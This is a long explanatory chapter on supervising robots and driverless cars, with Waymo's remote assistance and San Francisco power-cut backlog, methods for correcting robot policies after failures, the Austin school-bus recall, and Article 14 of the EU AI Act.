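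| Automatic braking | Usually a rule about time to collision, often applied to objects that a neural network has recognised | Brake |
| Patriot in 2003 | Fixed criteria for classifying radar signals | Recommend firing, or fire |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A rule applied to one sensor | Push the nose down |
| Waymo and Cruise | Neural networks for much of the perception and planning, combined with conventional software | Brake, steer or pull over |

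In the table, systems that follow rules are not consistently safer than those that use neural networks. The Patriot and the 737 MAX followed rules, while Waymo's cars rely heavily on networks and have a good safety record. Rules do make it easier to find out beforehand how a system will behave.

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For Auto GCAS's 1,670 pull-ups, that limit is 0.18%. Engineers have further grounds for confidence in Auto GCAS because it performs the same calculation over every mountain, and they can check it directly. With a neural network, they cannot assume that success in one scene carries over to another. For example, the policy that put soup in a basket failed when someone moved the basket five centimetres.

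Extensive experience can still justify trusting a network. Using it to show that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million situations would take about 3 million representative situations without a failure. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in a handful of cities. No kitchen robot has a comparable record, and retraining its policy could make part of whatever record it has obsolete. Waymo's results show that a system built largely on neural networks can outperform the average driver, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular robot arm is safe.

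The evidence from rule-based systems applies more directly to a simple emergency response that protects people from a neural network, such as a safety filter. It applies best to a wheeled robot that can brake to a standstill, because the hazard depends on distance and speed, as it does for a car. It applies less well to a robot arm, which has no single manoeuvre that is nearly always right in the way that pulling up is for a diving aircraft. The arm's filter may also depend on a neural network to recognise what is in the way.

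But even an imperfect filter can do better than a slow person. The filter Agarwal tested in simulation cut collisions by 58%, while the person in the opening example would prevent 39% of accidents. To match the filter, that person would have to respond in time to 60% of hazards instead of 40%.

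## One person supervising many robots

In most of the examples so far, each person supervised one robot or car. Few companies can afford that for long. A robot that works around the clock runs 168 hours a week, so watching it continuously takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, about as many as doing the job by hand would. A robotaxi or delivery robot saves much labour only if one person can supervise several.

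### How many robots one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without anyone's attention. They call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. If *NT* is the neglect time and *IT* the time the person spends on each intervention, the fan-out is

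$$FO=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}$$

If each robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can supervise ten robots, a fan-out of 10. The person spends a minute with each and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use a related equation based on how long a robot stays active, and describe how to measure that time.

In practice, robots need help at irregular times. Suppose they still work for an average of 9 minutes before needing an average of 1 minute of help, but both times vary at random (following exponential distributions). With ten robots, an average of 7.5 are then working, 0.8 are getting help and 1.7 are waiting for it. A robot waits an average of two minutes for one minute of help. With five robots, the average wait drops to half a minute, but the company is paying a person who has nothing to do for about half the time.

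The time lost in switching between robots further lowers the number one person can supervise. So does checking on a robot too early because the supervisor underestimates how long it can operate alone.

A high fan-out can also be misleading. If a company measures neglect time by how long its robots go without asking for help, a robot that makes mistakes without noticing them will appear very independent.

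### Waymo's shared pool of agents

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for more than 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars, according to its letter to Senator Markey. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to any free agent with the right certification, so no agent watches a fixed group of cars. The exchange typically lasts only seconds. According to Waymo, the car's software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

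About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A team in the United States handles the most complex events, such as collisions and contact with the police.

Cars wait much less for help when all the agents share all the cars. Suppose agents take 30 seconds per answer on average and are busy 90% of the time. If each agent had a separate group of 43 cars, a car would wait about 2.4 minutes on average. With one queue for all 70 agents, the average wait would be about a second, because each car could go to the first free agent. This assumes that the cars ask for help independently of one another.

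*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, the larger fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

### Companies that do not say how often people help

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars request help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, but none gave a figure, and they offered various reasons in their letters.

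| Company | Reason for giving no figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Trade secrets; also considers the raw number of requests irrelevant because cars resolve most of them alone |
| May Mobility | Confidential; the rate keeps changing, and figures without a standard definition could mislead |
| Tesla | Trade secrets and confidential business practices |
| Nuro | Confidentiality, security and privacy |
| Aurora | The frequency "varies"; operational details are proprietary |
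| Motional and Zoox | None stated |

May Mobility has a point that companies can define an intervention differently. A company could count a car's request that nobody answers, an answer that changes nothing, or an answer that sends the car down a different path. But companies could publish all three numbers with their definitions. Motional disclosed only what its requests are about. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total rose or fell.

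Waymo's other figures do not give the rate either. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If 70 agents worked nonstop and took 30 seconds per answer, they could give one answer every 2.8 miles, or about one per mile at 10 seconds per answer. The real rate may be far lower than both of these.

Senator Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the companies' remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

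### Delivery robots in Seoul

Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports figures from Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin. More than 20 of its robots serve part of Seoul's Gangnam district and together travel over 7,000 kilometres a month. One remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in 2025. The company attributes its gains to a new monitoring system, which gives operators a specific task when a robot needs help instead of making them watch every robot constantly. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original number.

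The 99.2% is a share of distance, although the headline refers to journeys. The remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres a month for the whole fleet. The percentage doesn't measure how much of an operator's time the robots take, because a robot that waits ten minutes at a kerb for help adds nothing to the distance. The 0.8% would mean that one person could handle 125 robots only if operators' time were proportional to that distance.

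Counts of remote operators can also omit other people who keep the robots running. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul where the government supports trials. They do not name the companies, so their findings may not apply to Baemin. Field operators in ordinary clothes and face masks followed the robots with smartphones and controllers, though the robots seemed to travel alone. The operators adjusted routes and speeds and fixed technical faults. They hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, and came out only if someone had trouble. In the mornings, they drove the robots by hand to their waiting places.

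Shop staff had extra work too. They carried orders outside and loaded them, split large orders among several robots, and dealt with an app that kept beeping if they were slow to open a robot's lid. One worker alone at the counter could not keep up with the alerts. A company can therefore report many robots per remote operator while other people, some of whom it does not employ, do part of the work.

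### When requests outnumber the agents

Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of 3,000 cars asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive per minute and the agents keep up easily. If each car asks once every 20 minutes, 150 arrive per minute, and the backlog at first grows by 10 a minute.

The backlog keeps growing if the cars continue driving and sending requests while they wait, but it levels off if each car stops until it gets its answer, because a stopped car cannot send another request. In that case, the agents still answer 140 requests a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars gets an answer every 3,000/140 = 21.4 minutes. A car that drives for 20 of those minutes spends the other 1.4 waiting for and receiving its answer. The table shows where the queue settles.

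| Driving time between requests | Average wait for a free agent | Cars driving | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Almost none | 2,975 | Almost none |
| 20 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 2,800 | 130 |
| 5 minutes | 15.9 minutes | 700 | 2,230 |

The remaining cars are getting their answers. If each car makes one request per 5 minutes of driving, three quarters of the fleet is standing still even though the agents are working as fast as they can. Stopping may be cautious, but a car that stops in a traffic lane blocks other people.

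### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. The company introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many of the confirmation requests came close together, and the agents fell behind.

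The following account of how the problem developed draws on Waymo's (2026) filing to California's robotaxi regulator and the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the failed electrical substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
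| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, but a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way and delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo because a car is blocking a fire crew, and a dispatcher is still on hold at 5:53 |
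| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, up to 64 cases by San Francisco's count. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

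San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case delaying a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes the true numbers are higher because its staff prioritized the emergency over paperwork.

The queue for telephone help was also too long. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

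The number of dark signals alone cannot explain the backlog. Even if cars had asked for confirmation at all 7,000, 70 agents could have answered every request in 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. Waymo gave its staffing figure two months later, so fewer agents may have been on duty that day. Otherwise, the requests must have arrived within a very short time or taken much longer to answer, or something else must have slowed the agents down.

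In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates about several possible causes. Poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. The cars may have rejected the agents' advice. Some cars were also blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot receive advice. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

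At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. San Francisco still wants to know where they happened and how long they lasted, so that it can plan for the next emergency.

Waymo has made two main changes to its system. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which lets cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests. The company has promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

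### When many robots need help at once

A shared pool of agents works well when one car's trouble is unrelated to another's. A power cut, a flood or a failed mobile network affects many robots at the same time. A software update can too, because robots that run the same neural network have the same weaknesses. A faulty update could make a whole fleet ask for help on the same morning, or make the same mistake without asking for help.

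Companies have the fewest people per robot when their robots are most reliable, which makes such an event harder to handle. Suppose each robot normally sends *q* requests an hour, and the company employs enough staff to answer *m* times the normal load. If an event makes a share *s* of the fleet send one request each at the same moment, the time needed to answer them all, leaving routine requests aside, is

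$$T=\frac{s}{m\,q}$$

With 3,000 cars each sending one request an hour and 70 agents who can answer 140 requests a minute, *m*, the ratio of capacity to routine demand, is 2.8. If a third of the cars send requests at once, the agents need about 7 minutes to answer all 1,000. If better software then reduces routine requests to one per car every ten hours, and the company cuts its staff to 7, the agents are no busier on an ordinary day, but they need about 71 minutes to answer the same 1,000 requests.

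The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so a company that hires agents in proportion to its fleet can answer a burst just as quickly with 20,000 cars as with 3,000. But if the cars are all in the same city, the larger fleet will have more of them stopped in the streets waiting for an agent, and they are more likely to block one another.

A company can keep spare agents for such events, although they will have little to do most days. It can also take robots out of service before the queue gets too long. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Taking robots out of service works only if the company does it early. San Francisco received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended its service, when many cars still had to get off the streets.

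Waymo's map of power cuts reduces *s* instead. One person's decision to mark a region can replace thousands of separate confirmations, and it takes effect before the cars reach the intersections. But this works only for types of events that somebody has foreseen. Marking a power cut would not help a car get around rubble after an earthquake, and agents might have no working connection to help it. San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each fleet, and to make companies test them with the city's emergency services if the city requests it.

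## Reviewing and correcting a robot after it has acted

In retrospective oversight, people examine what a robot has done and then correct it, withdraw it or penalise the company that runs it. Waymo's software changes after the San Francisco power cut are one example. The process has six steps, and a failure at any of them can leave the fault in place.

| Step | What people do | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
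| Record | Save sensor data, commands and software version | The recorder lacks the data that matter |
| Notice | Find the runs that went wrong | Nobody sees the failure, or software counts it as a success |
| Diagnose | Work out the cause | Two different faults look the same from outside |
| Change | Retrain the network, rewrite code or add a limit | The change covers only some cases |
| Test | Check that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken | There are too few tests, or they are unlike real use |
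| Redeploy | Send the new version to every robot | Some robots keep the old version for weeks, or all of them get a new fault |

### What a recorder can show

In 2017 the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, an "ethical black box" that continuously stores sensor readings and data about the robot's internal state.

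For a robot run by a neural network, a useful recording includes the camera images, the instruction, the predicted action chunks, the commands that reached the motors, and the version of the weights. If the policy starts from random numbers, as diffusion policies do, the recording must include those too. Engineers can then run the network again on the same inputs and get nearly the same motion. They can also change one thing, for example by erasing a glass from the image, and see whether the motion changes.

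Storage limits how much data a robot can keep. If a policy takes in four colour images of 640 by 480 pixels twice a second, the images fill about 27 gigabytes an hour uncompressed. Compression alters the pixels slightly, so rerunning the policy on them may produce a different motion. A recorder could keep only the last minute before a collision or an alarm, but it would lose every failure that caused neither.

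A recording of a robot's actions does not show why the network produced them. Investigators of the crash in Tempe could see that the software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, because one stage of the software assigned those labels. A policy that turns images directly into commands has no such stage, and researchers can interpret only part of its internal activity. Rerunning the policy with altered images shows what influenced one motion, but not how the policy will act in a different kitchen.

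Somebody also has to notice that a run went wrong. In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push a plug into a socket. The side camera did not always show whether the plug was fully in, but a person standing there could see it, so the researchers had a person label each attempt as a success or a failure.

### Why small errors grow

Engineers often correct a policy by adding new examples to its training data. Examples of the robot's own mistakes are especially valuable when the policy learns by imitation, because demonstrations mostly show situations that a skilled person gets into. If the arm drifts two centimetres to one side, the camera shows something unfamiliar, the next command is more likely to be wrong, and the arm drifts further.

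Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it has made none before. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at step *t* spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

$$\epsilon\,\left[T+(T-1)+\dots+1\right]=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

In a task of *T* = 100 steps with an error rate of ε = 0.1% per step, a policy that never recovers from a mistake averages about 5 bad steps, while one that recovers immediately averages only 0.1. The general bound is ε*T*², because ε may be an average over the task, with the mistakes concentrated at the start, where they spoil the most steps.

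*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

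In effect, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the expert is asked whether the policy's action was right and, if not, what it should have done. The training data gradually come to include the places where the policy's own errors lead. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\leq J(\pi^{*})+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

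Here *J* is the expected total cost of a run, π\* is the expert, and ε_N is the training error remaining on the situations the policies reached in *N* rounds. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The last term does not grow with the length of the task.

If the expert can always undo a slip in three steps, *u* is 3, and the policy's cost on the 100-step task with an error of 0.1% exceeds the expert's by at most 0.3 plus the constant. But DAgger teaches a policy to recover, which helps only if recovery is possible. If a slip breaks the bowl, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of the task length.

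In the original tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert.

### Learning from takeovers

An expert can take their time labelling a recording, but labelling situations live while a car is moving is awkward, because the expert turns a steering wheel without being fully in control of it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can make driving less safe. It probably also makes the labels worse, because the car seems to respond late.

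In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until a person takes over completely, and the person's actions during the takeover become training data. The software also learns how uncertain the policy typically is when people step in, and uses this to predict where the trained policy will do badly. In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and plain imitation.

A takeover also shows when the person lost confidence in the robot. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use this information in a system called Sirius. It sorts the recorded steps into demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, human interventions, and the robot's actions just before an intervention. Each category *c* gets the weight

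$$w(c)=\frac{P^{*}(c)}{P(c)}$$

where *P* is the category's actual share of the data and *P*\* the share it should have in training. If interventions are 10% of the data but should count for half, each gets a weight of 5. The robot's actions just before an intervention get a low weight, because they probably led to the trouble. The policy's success rate was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on physical robots than with the best earlier methods. Sirius also did at least as well when it kept only 15% of the data, which eases the storage problem.

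The person's correction may not be the best action, and imitating it can hold a policy back. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, therefore let the policy learn by trial and error while also pulling it towards the person's action and away from the one the person rejected. The strength of this pull in a situation *s* approximates

$$\beta(s)=\sigma\left(Q(s,a_{\text{person}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\right)$$

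where *Q* estimates how well the task will go after an action and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the person's action is better by 2, β is 0.88. If the policy has improved so much that its own action is better by 2, β is 0.12, and the old correction has little influence. On three tasks with a physical arm, this method needed much less human intervention than earlier ones. When the task was to ring a bell, it also taught the arm to press from above. Without the preferences, the arm often moved sideways near the bell, where it could knock it over.

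HiL-ResRL, the system that learned to insert plugs, leaves the original vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small second network to adjust its commands:

$$a=a_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{correction}}$$

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, keeps the adjustments small. After 1.5 hours of training on physical robots, the average success rate was above 95%. The tasks were taken from factory work, such as standing a plug upright or inserting it into a hole. A person watched during training, corrected the arm with a 3D mouse, and ended the attempt if the arm got into a dangerous position. The result therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn a narrow task under supervision, but gives little evidence about faults that appear once nobody is watching.

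### Correcting a fault with one sentence

Some faults can be corrected without retraining the policy. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a video of a failed run and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model translates the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds this adjustment to the policy's commands on later runs.

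After Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a physical robot arm, it missed most of its grasps. In each of two tests with familiar objects, corrections raised its success from 10 of 30 attempts to 30 of 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. The arm failed all 30 times at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with and without a correction, because the policy abandoned the task after at most one step.

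The method can correct only a motion that is too large, too small or badly timed. In simulation, this was the problem for fewer than a quarter of the instructions that two policies failed at. More often, the policy misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object. The corrections worked best where a task failed the same way every time. They fixed 9 of 10 failed attempts to put a bowl in a drawer, but worked worst for closing the drawer, which failed differently each time. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so ordinary users may do less well.

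### How a repair can break something else

A correction that helps a failing run can ruin one that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues tested one correction on all 50 runs of a task in which a robot arm puts a mug in a microwave. It fixed 5 of the 9 failed runs but caused 8 of the 41 successful ones to fail, so total successes fell from 41 to 38. An engineer who replayed only the failed runs would have thought the correction worked, because the 8 new failures would not have shown up.

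The rarer the failures, the fewer successful runs a correction can break before it does more harm than good. If a policy fails in 1% of runs and a correction fixes the same share of failures as in the microwave task, the correction causes more failures than it fixes once it breaks more than about 0.56% of the successful runs.

Retraining a robot to correct one behaviour can change others, because the same weights produce many behaviours. New examples of placing a bowl gently may also change how the arm places a pan. Engineers can mix the old demonstrations into the new training, as PHIL does, but this protects only behaviour that the demonstrations cover. If they leave the original network unchanged and keep the correction separate, as HiL-ResRL does, they can at least switch the correction off.

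### How many clean runs a repair needs

If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the fault is rarer than *p*, engineers need enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without the fault, under conditions that resemble real use. At two minutes per run, a robot would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. If the fault appears once, the total needed rises to about 47,000 runs.

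Finding the fault is also slow. At 20 runs a day, a single robot would show a one-in-10,000 fault about once every 500 days. A fleet of 5,000 such robots would show it ten times a day, which would give engineers plenty of examples, but the failures would continue at that rate until they repaired it.

A fleet can also test a repair quickly, at some risk. If all 5,000 robots get the repaired version, they complete 30,000 runs in about seven hours, but a serious new fault would affect all of them. If only 1% of the fleet gets it first, far fewer people are exposed to a new fault, but the same test takes 30 days.

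Robots that keep learning may never complete such a test. If a company has 100 of these robots and retrains them every week, each version completes only 14,000 runs before the next one replaces it. Sirius even trains the next policy while the robot works with the current one. Once the next policy replaces it, the version that people reviewed is no longer in use. The company can freeze a version long enough to test it, but must then wait to use what the robots have since learned.

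### School buses in Austin

Incidents in Austin, Texas, show how these steps can go wrong. The school district there has cameras on all 519 of its buses to record vehicles that pass while children are getting on or off. The cameras repeatedly recorded Waymo's cars doing this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's cars receive a software release dated 20 August |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
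| 17 October | The road safety regulator NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The cars receive the correction |
| 20 November | The district reports five passes since 5 November and demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run times |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 reported passes |
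| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 cars |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | More cars pass stopped buses |
| 25 March | Another car passes a stopped bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the correction worked |

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, the feature could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour until another part of the software changed.

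Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus, and all the cars had the correction 56 days later. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall after every car had the correction, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Topka (2025) had emailed Waymo on the regulator's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, to ask whether it would file a recall and whether it had stopped driving at school-run times. Waymo had refused to stop driving at those times, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

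Some cars did not receive the correction until 17 November, so the five passes after 5 November do not prove that it failed. The later passes are stronger evidence of a remaining problem. But the one on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, and a correction to the car's yielding behaviour could not have prevented that error. Footage from a camera on the bus does not show which of the two faults caused a pass.

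In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in total. A short test reveals little about a rare fault. Even if a car approached a bus 100 times without a fault, that would show only that it fails less than about 3% of the time. The parking lot also had no ordinary traffic.

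Accident investigators at the NTSB added the March incident to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The inquiry is still open. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months and notes that its recommendations will not be binding. He also points out that if the fault was new, the safe miles Waymo's cars drove earlier were evidence about different software.

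NHTSA's new review covers 2,895 cars. The regulator says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that opening a review does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed, and that the regulator is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

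Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Austin counted 19 passes in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. At that rate, two weeks without a pass would be enough to conclude that passes had become less frequent, but it would take about 20 such weeks to show that they had fallen by 90%. The period Waymo describes is about 20 weeks long, excluding the summer holidays. If the cameras missed nothing and the cars met as many buses as before, passes in Austin have probably become much rarer, but getting that evidence took most of a year.

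A temporary limit can protect people while engineers work on a repair. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company had no final fix for the freeway problem, so it kept its cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The Austin school district had asked for a similar limit, covering about eight hours of each school day.

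### Where review is enough

Defenders of oversight after the fact can point to aviation. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, partly because of accident investigation and partly because of better engines, training and warning systems. One investigation can protect every later flight, as with the changes to the collision-avoidance system TCAS and its rules after the collision over Überlingen.

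Investigation can also be too slow. Boeing began working on a software change after the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, but the change was not ready when a second aircraft crashed in March 2019.

Review cannot prevent the harm that prompts it, because it begins after the last point at which someone could have intervened. It works best when failures are frequent enough to study, mild enough to tolerate during study, and similar enough for one repair to cover them, and when that repair reaches every robot quickly. After Austin put cameras on its buses, illegal passes by all drivers fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, but each driver had to learn separately. A correct software update fixes an error across a whole fleet in days.

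Warehouse robots that pick up parcels meet these conditions well. Suppose 100 arms each make 600 picks an hour, and one pick in 10,000 ends with a dropped parcel. Engineers get six examples of the failure an hour, each of which costs little, and they can test a repair on 30,000 picks in half an hour. Sorting machines and robot vacuum cleaners are similar, provided that the company can collect the recordings. Delivery robots also meet the conditions when the failure is getting stuck at a kerb, but not when it is running into a person.

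Driverless cars fall in between. Hesitating too long at a junction is a frequent and mostly harmless fault that engineers can study. Driving past a stopped school bus also usually injures nobody, so investigators can learn from it before a child is hurt, but each pass that happens while they investigate puts children at risk.

A robot that lifts patients out of bed fails most of the conditions. At four lifts a day, one robot would need more than 20 years to complete 30,000. A thousand robots would need about a week, but if they dropped one patient in every 10,000 lifts, ten people would have to fall before engineers had ten failures to study. The same is true of surgical robots and heavy humanoids that work near children. For these uses, the limits and emergency responses have to work before the first failure, and review can only improve them afterwards.

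## Legal duties to supervise, and who is responsible

After an accident, who should pay for the harm or be punished for it depends partly on who had a legal duty to supervise the robot, and on whether that person could really have done so. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written such duties, but several do not apply yet and others are still bills.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

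The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its toughest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include some of the AI in products that could injure people. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to:

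- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These duties apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and the article sets no reaction time. Whether a person can fulfil the last duty depends on the robot's speed. If a surprised supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to start the brakes, a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 1.5 metres before it begins to slow down. A stop button may meet the wording of the rule without protecting anyone within that distance. A safe halt also depends more on the engineers than on the person pressing the button, because a humanoid robot may fall over when it loses power.

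Makers can build oversight measures into the robot beforehand. A speed limit or a safety filter might count, and neither depends on anyone's reactions. But people must still be able to oversee the robot while it runs.

The duty concerning automation bias is easier to meet formally, because a maker can warn supervisors about the bias and the article does not require evidence that they check the robot any better afterwards. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the division of responsibility between the makers and users of AI as asymmetric. The maker has to enable supervisors to be aware of the bias, but the company using the robot usually decides how long shifts last and how many robots each person supervises, which also affect supervisors' attention.

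Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. This is practical because there is time to check a match before acting on it, whereas a robot arm in motion can't wait for people to check each movement.

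### When Article 14 applies to robots

No robot has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery, which includes most industrial robots. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer should then no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

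| Robot | Oversight rules | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Factory or warehouse robot with high-risk AI | Requirements based on Article 14, within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that performs remote biometric identification | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with high-risk AI | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |

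Driverless cars come under separate vehicle safety law, and the AI Act excludes military systems.

Models already on sale before the start date are exempt from Article 14 as long as their design does not change significantly. For example, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a surgical robot by then can keep selling that model. Developers may retrain a robot's neural network every few weeks, so the exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

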